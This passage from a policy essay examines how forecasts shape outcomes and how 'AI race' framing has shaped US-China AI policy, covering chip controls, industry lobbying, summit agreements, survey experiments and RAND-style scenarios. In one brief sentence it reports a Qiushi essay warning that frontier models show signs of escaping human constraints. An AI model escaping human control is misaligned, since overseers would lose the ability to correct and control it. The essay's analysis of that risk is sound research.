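| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
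| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |

The pull follows a model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), in which the true probability is a weighted average of the forecast and p, the probability without any forecast:

g(f) = αf + (1 − α)p

Here α is 0.6 and p is 0.5. The only correct forecast is 0.5. Publishing a forecast of 0.8 raises the probability of a race to 0.68, so the forecast looks more accurate than it was, but it is still too high. If the forecaster then publishes 0.68, the probability falls to about 0.61. Each revision removes 40% of the remaining error, so the forecasts approach 0.5.

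With tipping, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would each prove correct if published, and publishing one helps determine which is correct, much as players' expectations help determine which equilibrium they reach in a stag hunt. The forecast of 0.5 is unstable. If a forecaster publishes 0.6, the probability becomes 0.65, and if the forecaster keeps revising the forecast to match the new probability, it reaches 0.97 after five revisions.

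When a forecast can prompt governments to prevent what it predicts, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose the forecaster publishes a risk of 0.8. Governments are alarmed and negotiate, and the risk drops to 0.2. If the forecaster instead publishes 0.2, governments do nothing and the risk is 0.8. The 1954 proof does not apply here because it requires g, the function from the published forecast to the resulting risk, to be continuous, and this g jumps at 0.5.

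Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can recover some accuracy by randomising. A forecaster who publishes 0.49 half the time and 0.50 the other half would be right on average, since the risk would be 0.8 in half the cases and 0.2 in the rest. This would be little use to a government, because every forecast would be wrong by about 30 percentage points.

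The problem mostly disappears if the forecaster does not know exactly what triggers prevention. Suppose the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A forecast of 0.5 then has an even chance of causing prevention, so given what the forecaster knows, the probability of a race is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches the forecast. A forecast of 0.5 would also be correct if governments increased their efforts gradually as the forecast rose, so that g(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f.

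*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think continuous reactions are rare in real societies. This objection is stronger for AI than for elections because few governments are involved. But forecasters seldom know exactly when a government will act, so their estimate of the reaction can still be continuous.

Finding the correct forecast is a more serious difficulty. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. If governments reacted only half as strongly in the gradual example, the correct forecast would be about 0.62 instead of 0.5. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist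 unless it uses a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility but does not help much with making a forecast.

### Accuracy and influence

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. If a video site's model predicts that someone will like a video and the site displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it. The company then retrains the model on data the model has influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model, mainly that the data must not react too strongly to the model. A stable model fits the behaviour it causes, but another model might be more accurate because it steers people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

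Forecasters can face a similar temptation. In the example of a pull towards the forecast, the expected Brier score is

0.2 + 0.2f − 0.2f²

The correct forecast of 0.5 gets the worst available score, 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each wrong by 20 percentage points, but they get a better score, 0.20, because they push the outcome closer to certainty. In a more extreme example from Perdomo, a forecast of 0.5 again scores about 0.25, and a forecast of 0 or 1 scores 0.01.

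Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score can be wrong. This can happen under every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. In their simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points. They can design rules that nearly remove the problem for yes-or-no questions if the forecaster's influence is limited, but not for questions with more than two possible outcomes. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of insight when the forecaster is influential.

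### Moore's law

The best-documented case of a forecast that became a target comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five data points and saw that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He predicted 65,000 components by 1975, which proved quite accurate. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

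By then Moore had co-founded Intel, which could keep up this pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, describes how he and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry and established shared technology roadmaps. According to Semiconductor Digest, the American industry's 1994 roadmap extended existing trends to 2010 and became international in 1999. A company that made chip-printing machines could then plan for a particular year and expect its suppliers and customers to do the same. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to its schedule.

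This is good evidence that the forecast influenced the industry, but it doesn't show by how much. Chips had already improved at about the predicted rate for a decade before 1975, long before there was a national roadmap, so much of the later progress might have happened anyway. The law was also less accurate than it looks. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that it was a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed. In 1975, for example, Moore expected progress to slow in about five years, but it slowed almost immediately because a promising type of memory chip failed. His two-year rate was right, but chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

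Moore's law probably helped companies keep to a pace that was already technically possible. A roadmap calling for the number of transistors on a chip to double every month would have failed even if every company had believed it.

### How much influence forecasts have

Most forecasts are too obscure to affect what they predict. If the weight on the forecast in the pull model is 0.02 instead of 0.6, publishing a forecast of 0.9 raises the probability of a race only from 0.50 to 0.508. A forecaster can safely ignore an effect that small. Even when a forecast reaches the people it concerns, the effect may be modest. Teachers' expectations influence how pupils perform, but Simply Psychology's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* notes that modern studies find a small effect, because most of the expectations were already accurate.

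Forecasts about AI may be an exception, since an obscure report can have a large effect if one of its readers is a president or the head of an AI company. But nobody can measure g for such a report, because that would require publishing different forecasts in otherwise identical situations and comparing the results. Even for elections, which are frequent and heavily polled, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that studies differ on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. A race to AGI may happen only once. Forecasters can often guess whether publication will make an event more or less likely, but they can rarely guess by how much.

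### Scoring warnings that people heeded

Under ordinary scoring, a forecaster whose warning reduces a risk can score worse than one who waits. In the prevention example, publishing a forecast of 0.8 brings the risk down to 0.2, so the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.52, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A forecaster who waits until governments have acted and then publishes 0.2 has an expected score of 0.16.

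It is fairer to ask in advance for two probabilities of a race, such as 80% if governments do nothing and 20% if they negotiate. If they negotiate and no race follows, the 20% forecast gets a score of 0.04. The 80% forecast gets no score, because its condition was not met. With enough warnings, some heeded and some ignored, a judge could score both kinds of forecast. The ignored warnings may not be typical, though, since governments are more likely to act on warnings backed by strong evidence.

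President Kennedy's 1963 warning about the spread of nuclear weapons applied only if prevention failed, so the fact that there were far fewer nuclear powers in 1975 than he had warned of neither refutes nor confirms it.

Comparing places that prepared differently can help show whether a warning was accurate. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored years as two digits. American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and little went wrong there or in Italy and South Korea, where organisations had prepared much less. This suggests that the warnings exaggerated the danger, though Italy and South Korea also benefited from software that American companies had already fixed.

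When a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster can claim that people heeded the warning and prevented it. This claim is credible only if there is evidence that someone acted on the warning before the danger passed, and that the action could plausibly have prevented the disaster. Forecasters can also seal a prediction until after the event, which tests their accuracy without letting the prediction affect the outcome but also prevents it from serving as a warning.

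### Deciding what to publish

When several forecasts would each prove correct if published, a forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, where 10%, 60% or 90% would each turn out to be right if published. The newspaper should publish 10%, which is as honest as the other two and much better for depositors. This is only safe if the newspaper knows how readers will react; otherwise, it may reassure people about a bank that is about to fail.

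Publishing a forecast that its author does not believe is harder to defend. A researcher who thinks the risk of a disaster is 30% might publish 60% to frighten governments into acting. This could work once, but if readers find out, they will discount the next warning even if it is accurate. The researcher could instead publish 30% and explain why that risk justifies action.

Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people to AI, which may speed up its development, while pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. A company that needs investors therefore has a reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon. But that prediction may also persuade governments to regulate AI, so even the company may not know whether publishing it will bring AGI closer.

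The effect of an alarming forecast depends on how its readers are likely to respond. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding traffic. A warning about a dangerous AI accident is usually worth publishing, because readers who believe it have a reason to take more care. A warning that a rival will race is riskier if governments are trackers, because they may respond by racing too. The "AI race" may be a self-fulfilling forecast of this kind. Withholding a warning is also risky, since governments cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard about. Forecasters who expect a race can still publish their estimate, but they should avoid calling the race inevitable and should state how likely each side is to hold back if it expects the other to do so.

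## How forecasts and framings have shaped AI policy

A forecast's effect on a government is hard to measure, but documents sometimes show what officials expected when they made a decision and whether they changed course after being proved wrong. The closest precedent for the "AI race" is the missile gap, a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans expected in the late 1950s but that never appeared.

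### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A committee of outside experts warned President Eisenhower in November that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

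The agencies were estimating what Soviet industry could build and knew much less about what Soviet leaders had decided to build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the worst interpretation by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

That same month, Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate about a missile gap, and he raised the issue again in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. American spy planes had found no sign of large missile deployments, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower did not want to publish the evidence.

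In February 1961, less than three weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House denied having reached a conclusion. Satellite photographs soon showed that McNamara was right. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. The United States already had dozens of ICBMs, and more missiles on submarines.

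Kennedy had meanwhile asked Congress to speed up the land-based Minuteman and submarine-based Polaris missile programmes, and his administration kept expanding both after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines with 656 missiles. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs so quickly that by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

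The strategic scholar Desmond Ball found that other pressures kept Kennedy's missile orders high in the autumn of 1961, when he could have cut them if the forecast had been the only reason for the American build-up. The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles, Kennedy had promised stronger defences, and McNamara thought Congress would not accept fewer than 1,000. The forecast probably hastened the first orders but explains little of the final number.

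### From a commission's warning to chip controls

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states with a finish line and a single winner. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017. That year, the Chinese State Council published a plan for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

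In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up with Eric Schmidt as chair, warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade if trends did not change. The commission called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the United States to be at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

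In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, on the grounds that China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The policy thus relied on a forecast that computing power would largely determine future military strength.

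There is fairly good evidence that this belief influenced the decision. Transformer, drawing on reporting by Wired, traces the controls to a few officials who had worked together on AI and security before joining the White House, one of them at Schmidt's commission. The controls also reduced American chip companies' sales, so they are hard to explain as a favour to industry. But the commission helped to extend a policy that had already begun, since the US government had pressed the Dutch government in 2019 to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and had cut Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020.

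The Commerce Department did not mention AGI. According to Transformer, the idea that AGI was close and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it became popular among Biden's officials after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the controls. The idea therefore explains the later tightening of the controls better than it explains the original rule.

### A Manhattan Project and a plan for winning

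In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners argued that China was also racing to AGI and that whoever got there first could shift the balance of power, but their report contained little evidence of a Chinese programme of this kind. Congress has not set up the programme they recommended.

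*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the main economic and military benefits. It therefore calls for less regulation, faster approval of data centres, more government use of AI, and exports of American technology.

Some US officials see the AI race as a contest for global adoption rather than a race to AGI. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means the world runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". A country can win a contest for adoption by selling chips, but in a race to AGI it would want to withhold them. Officials have therefore invoked the AI race both to restrict chip sales to China and to allow some of them.

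In 2026 President Trump used the AI race mainly as a reason not to regulate. He cancelled the first draft of an executive order on AI, saying "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The next day Trump played down the need for checks and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nobody could score this forecast, because he did not specify what the winner would get.

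Carnegie's analysts reply that China has had the world's most extensive AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. This shows that a country can regulate heavily and still make fast progress. But China might have caught up sooner without the rules, and many of the early ones dealt with online information, not the development of powerful models.

The administration has itself intervened when it saw a security reason to do so. On 12 June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, and it later lifted them. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) describes these controls as the first the government had placed on a frontier model and not just on the chips it runs on.

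### Who promoted the race

Transformer's article draws on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, which treats technology companies and investors as power brokers in AI policy. The article's author also worked on the paper, so the two are not independent evidence. However, much of what they cite is public, so readers can check it.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025 Wang bought a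 full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War".

OpenAI's comments on the 2025 action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar arguments in Google's comments and suggests that such arguments present policy choices with several reasonable answers as questions of national survival. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* goes further and argues that, since the mid-2010s, mainly people with industry motives have used the arms-race idea, mostly to resist regulation.

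That seems too simple for the Biden years. Transformer also names research centres such as RAND and Georgetown's CSET, whose funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was worried about global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the funder's role. The promoters also wanted different things, since Anthropic supported tighter chip controls, which Nvidia opposed.

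### Cause or justification

The framing's popularity does not show that it caused the policies it accompanied. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks then said that R1 showed the president had been right, using the model's success to justify a decision made before its release.

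The cancelled executive order of 2026 is harder to judge. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason, which is better evidence than an adviser's later explanation. But he had opposed most AI regulation for years and might have cancelled the order even without a Chinese competitor. A stronger test would be whether he accepts more regulation when he thinks the American lead is large. In September he used the lead as an argument against regulation. If politicians treat both being ahead and being behind as reasons to go faster, a forecast of who is ahead will have little effect on what they do.

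The race argument has also failed to persuade lawmakers in some important cases. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a narrower safety law. In July 2025 supporters of a federal ban on state AI regulation gave similar warnings about China, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

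Conservatives helped defeat the ban, and some used the race with China to argue for regulation. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that Americans will not use AI they do not trust, so weak protections would slow adoption and help China.

Framing AI policy as a race with China has had more mixed results than Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at New America, suggested to Transformer: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The framing seems to raise a proposal's priority, and it may have been decisive for chip controls, which had few other supporters. It has been much less reliable on domestic regulation, where voters and state governments have strong interests of their own.

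### The case that the rivalry is real

People with a stake in a claim can still be right, and the missile gap is an imperfect comparison because China's AI industry is real, with its best models only months behind the American ones. Drexel (2026), of the Hudson Institute, points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". Cheap Chinese models are spreading abroad, and Drexel fears that they will bring censorship and surveillance tools with them. Even if American officials stopped using the word "race", Chinese companies would keep competing and both countries' armed forces would keep adopting AI.

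Defenders of chip controls also have evidence that the controls work. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek has a motive to complain about the bans, but also a motive to play down its weaknesses to investors and customers.

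These arguments do more to show that the two countries are rivals than that either could win permanently. Drexel himself thinks neither country is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. He notes that many developers of the atomic bomb expected a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly lasted four years. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win permanently. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in his 2026 essay "The Myth of the AI Race" that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

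Much depends on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. Drexel wrote in June 2026 that even many optimistic researchers had become sceptical of this, but METR's later evidence of faster progress makes his confidence look premature. Even rapid self-improvement would produce a single winner only if the leader could keep its methods from a rival a few months behind.

Some China hawks now reject the race framing on security grounds. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, describes a report in which Daniel Remler argues that advanced Chinese AI threatens American security however large the American lead is. He wants policymakers to measure what these systems can do instead of who is ahead. A government that followed his advice might be tougher on Chinese models than one that was only trying to win the race.

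### What China's leaders appear to want

China's main plans say little about AGI, though one would expect them to mention it prominently if Beijing were racing to build it. The AI+ initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese document that uses it may not be referring to a machine that matches people at everything.

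The Chinese government's actions support the same conclusion. It has not pooled the country's computing power, as it would probably need to do in a serious effort to reach AGI by Silicon Valley's methods. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, which makes a race to build the largest language model less attractive.

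Chinese leaders want to be ahead in AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi Jinping urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in the field. His language is competitive, but it does not imply that the competition has a fixed endpoint.

A shortage of advanced chips and capital may explain some of China's restraint, since it would make it hard for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI widely suits China's strengths in industry and mid-level talent. If the shortage does contribute, China's current aims are partly a result of American chip controls and could change if Chinese companies got many more chips.

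They could also change if Chinese leaders came to believe in superintelligence. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. One essay does not set policy, and its effect is hard to predict. A leader who thinks superintelligence is possible and dangerous has more reason to seek limits on it, but also more reason to fear that a rival will get it first.

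China seems to want to lead in AI but not to have organised itself around reaching AGI before the United States, though the evidence is better for its public programme than for anything secret. If American policy assumes that China is racing to AGI, it might still push China into doing so. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when Washington published the 2025 action plan, whose opening line refers to a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a forecast of a race would begin to cause one.

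### Talks between rivals

Trump and Xi have discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026. The May summit in Beijing produced an agreement to cooperate on "AI guardrails", which *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes as one of the summit's few concrete results. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

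Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the work on the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release as a next step. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

When the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent told CNBC that under the agreement AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", but he did not define a major action or say how compliance would be checked. The agreement covers far more than a similar one from November 2024, in which Biden and Xi said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to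 steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will also draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

These talks suggest that rhetoric is an unreliable guide to policy. Earlier in 2026, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within months he was negotiating safety measures with China. In November he said that American companies still had to keep their lead, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

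However, the race has limited what the talks cover. Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). They have not agreed to any limit on how fast either country trains more powerful systems, and disputes over chips continue. So far they have cooperated only where neither side has to give up much of its position in the race.

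### Experiments on framing

Experiments can separate a framing's effect from everything else that happens in politics, at least for the public. The most direct test is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by a research centre on AI governance. All respondents read that analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. Researchers then randomly assigned them to read nothing more or one of three short news articles:

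| Article | Effect on support for military AI spending | Effect on support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The US should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quote from a national security official | Little | Little |
| The race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk | Agreement fell by 27% | Little |
| The race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about common humanity | Little | Little |

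On average, respondents weakly agreed with both more military spending and cooperation. Many did not see the two as alternatives, since the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05 and 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported more spending.

This is weak evidence about race framing itself, because the comparison group had also read about an arms race. The experiment measured the effect of adding another message to that framing. The warning worked with Musk's quote but not with Hawking's, which is odd because both mentioned catastrophic war. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, or the appeal to common humanity distracted readers. The experiment made several comparisons, so the one large effect could also be partly luck.

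In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese companies, which made them more willing to share personal data. If the result holds more widely, American sanctions may help Chinese companies collect data while restricting their access to chips.

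*International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy* reports a related experiment on antitrust law, which found that Americans worry especially about rules that put their own companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The same worry may explain why opponents of AI regulation warn so often about falling behind.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 survey by Change Research, found that a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

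Support for stricter rules does not necessarily extend to international ones. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment in seven countries that randomly varied the features of proposed regulations. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, although China and the United States are the countries whose agreement matters most.

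All these studies measure public opinion, but a few officials made the decisions on chips and military AI. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a president's advisers. The studies are more relevant to domestic regulation, where legislators have to win elections.

### Other ways to frame AI

Each framing contains a forecast, and policymakers who adopt it tend to ask the questions that matter if the forecast is right.

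| Framing | Forecast it contains | What policymakers consider | What they may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The first to finish gains a lasting advantage | Chips, spending, espionage, speed | Accidents that would harm both sides |
| Inevitability | Somebody will build it whatever governments do | How to adapt and who benefits | Whether to delay or redirect it |
| Normal technology | AI will spread over decades, like electricity | Adoption, existing laws, resilience | Sudden jumps in capability |
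| Shared danger | Powerful AI could harm every country | Testing, warning channels, joint limits | Cheating, and the cost of falling behind |

Companies can benefit as much from claims that AGI is inevitable as from talk of an AI race. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI's promoters describe a future too vague and distant for anyone to check their promises, yet so certain that regulation looks pointless. This describes some company statements well, but several AGI forecasts have been specific enough to score. The paper is also theoretical and does not measure how much such statements affect policy.

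In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is an important but normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly enough for governments to respond, and they would rather make society resilient than try to control who has powerful models. Their view leads to sensible policies on hospitals, schools and labour markets, but it would leave a government badly prepared if AI sped up its own adoption.

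Treating AI as a shared danger makes cooperation look most natural, but that cooperation need not require a treaty or much trust. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on safety for its own reasons and learns from the other. China, for example, has rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots, and the United States could study how well they work without copying Chinese censorship. Neither side would have to verify what the other is doing, which is the hardest problem in arms control. But this approach does little about the danger that either government will deliberately take risks to get ahead.

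## Methods that treat decisions as variables

Policymakers can work out what would follow from several combinations of technology and decisions, and compare their options in each, instead of relying on one framing of AI. Analysts do this by writing scenarios, questioning experts, having people act out a crisis, or looking for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures.

### RAND's eight futures

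In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible worlds after the arrival of AGI, which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They read the research on AI and geopolitics, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, and revised them. They sort the scenarios by how many developers are close to the lead in AI and by who gains power.

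| Who gains | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Each scenario has a short story and a discussion of the conditions it would require. In the coalition scenario, the United States and its allies keep advanced chips from China and Russia, and American firms adopt AGI quickly. In Cold War 2, Washington and Beijing also try to deny each other what they need, but end up with roughly equal AGI, which only large firms and states can afford to build. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, export controls fail, and companies, criminals and small states all have their own systems.

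Comparing the scenarios helps show which decisions matter. The coalition scenario works only if allies such as Japan and South Korea go along with American export controls. It also requires that people can control AGI and that a technical lead is worth more than a rival's ability to copy, which Pavel and colleagues say is unclear.

This approach comes from assumption-based planning, a method RAND published in 1993. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, ask which could fail, and choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption failing. For the coalition scenario, a signpost might be an ally resuming sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

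The eight futures are better for finding assumptions than for choosing policies. Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome, but their table cannot show this, since all four outcomes appear under both centralised and decentralised development. They also sort the scenarios partly by who gains, so an official cannot look up a policy and see where it leads. They chose scenarios for their impact and give no probabilities. They interviewed mainly AI experts and acknowledge that this may give technical factors too much weight.

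Some of the labels also hide important choices. In the Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, but the United States and China both secretly keep developing it, and progress slows a lot without halting.

### Eight worlds and a plan for each

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, sort possible futures by their causes. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible worlds.

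| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls, seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Prepare the country for AI-enabled attacks |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
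| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and spread American systems early |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems, perhaps by making safe ones open |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G |

An official can test a single policy against all eight worlds. Chip controls should be as tight as possible in World 1, but in World 7 they might get in the way of selling American technology abroad. In World 3, where copying is easy, they are nearly useless if China has good chips of its own, but they still delay China if it copies by stealing or distilling models.

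Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and check that each policy makes sense there. Officials should then limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and favour policies that work in several worlds or that they can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for developments on the three questions and update the odds of each world.

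The essay doesn't give the probability of each world, which is harder to work out than the table suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is possible, a 50% chance that copying is hard, and a 40% chance that China races. If the three were independent, World 1 would have a 10% chance. But China has more reason to race if superintelligence is possible and copying is hard. If its chance of racing in those conditions is 80%, World 1 has a 20% chance.

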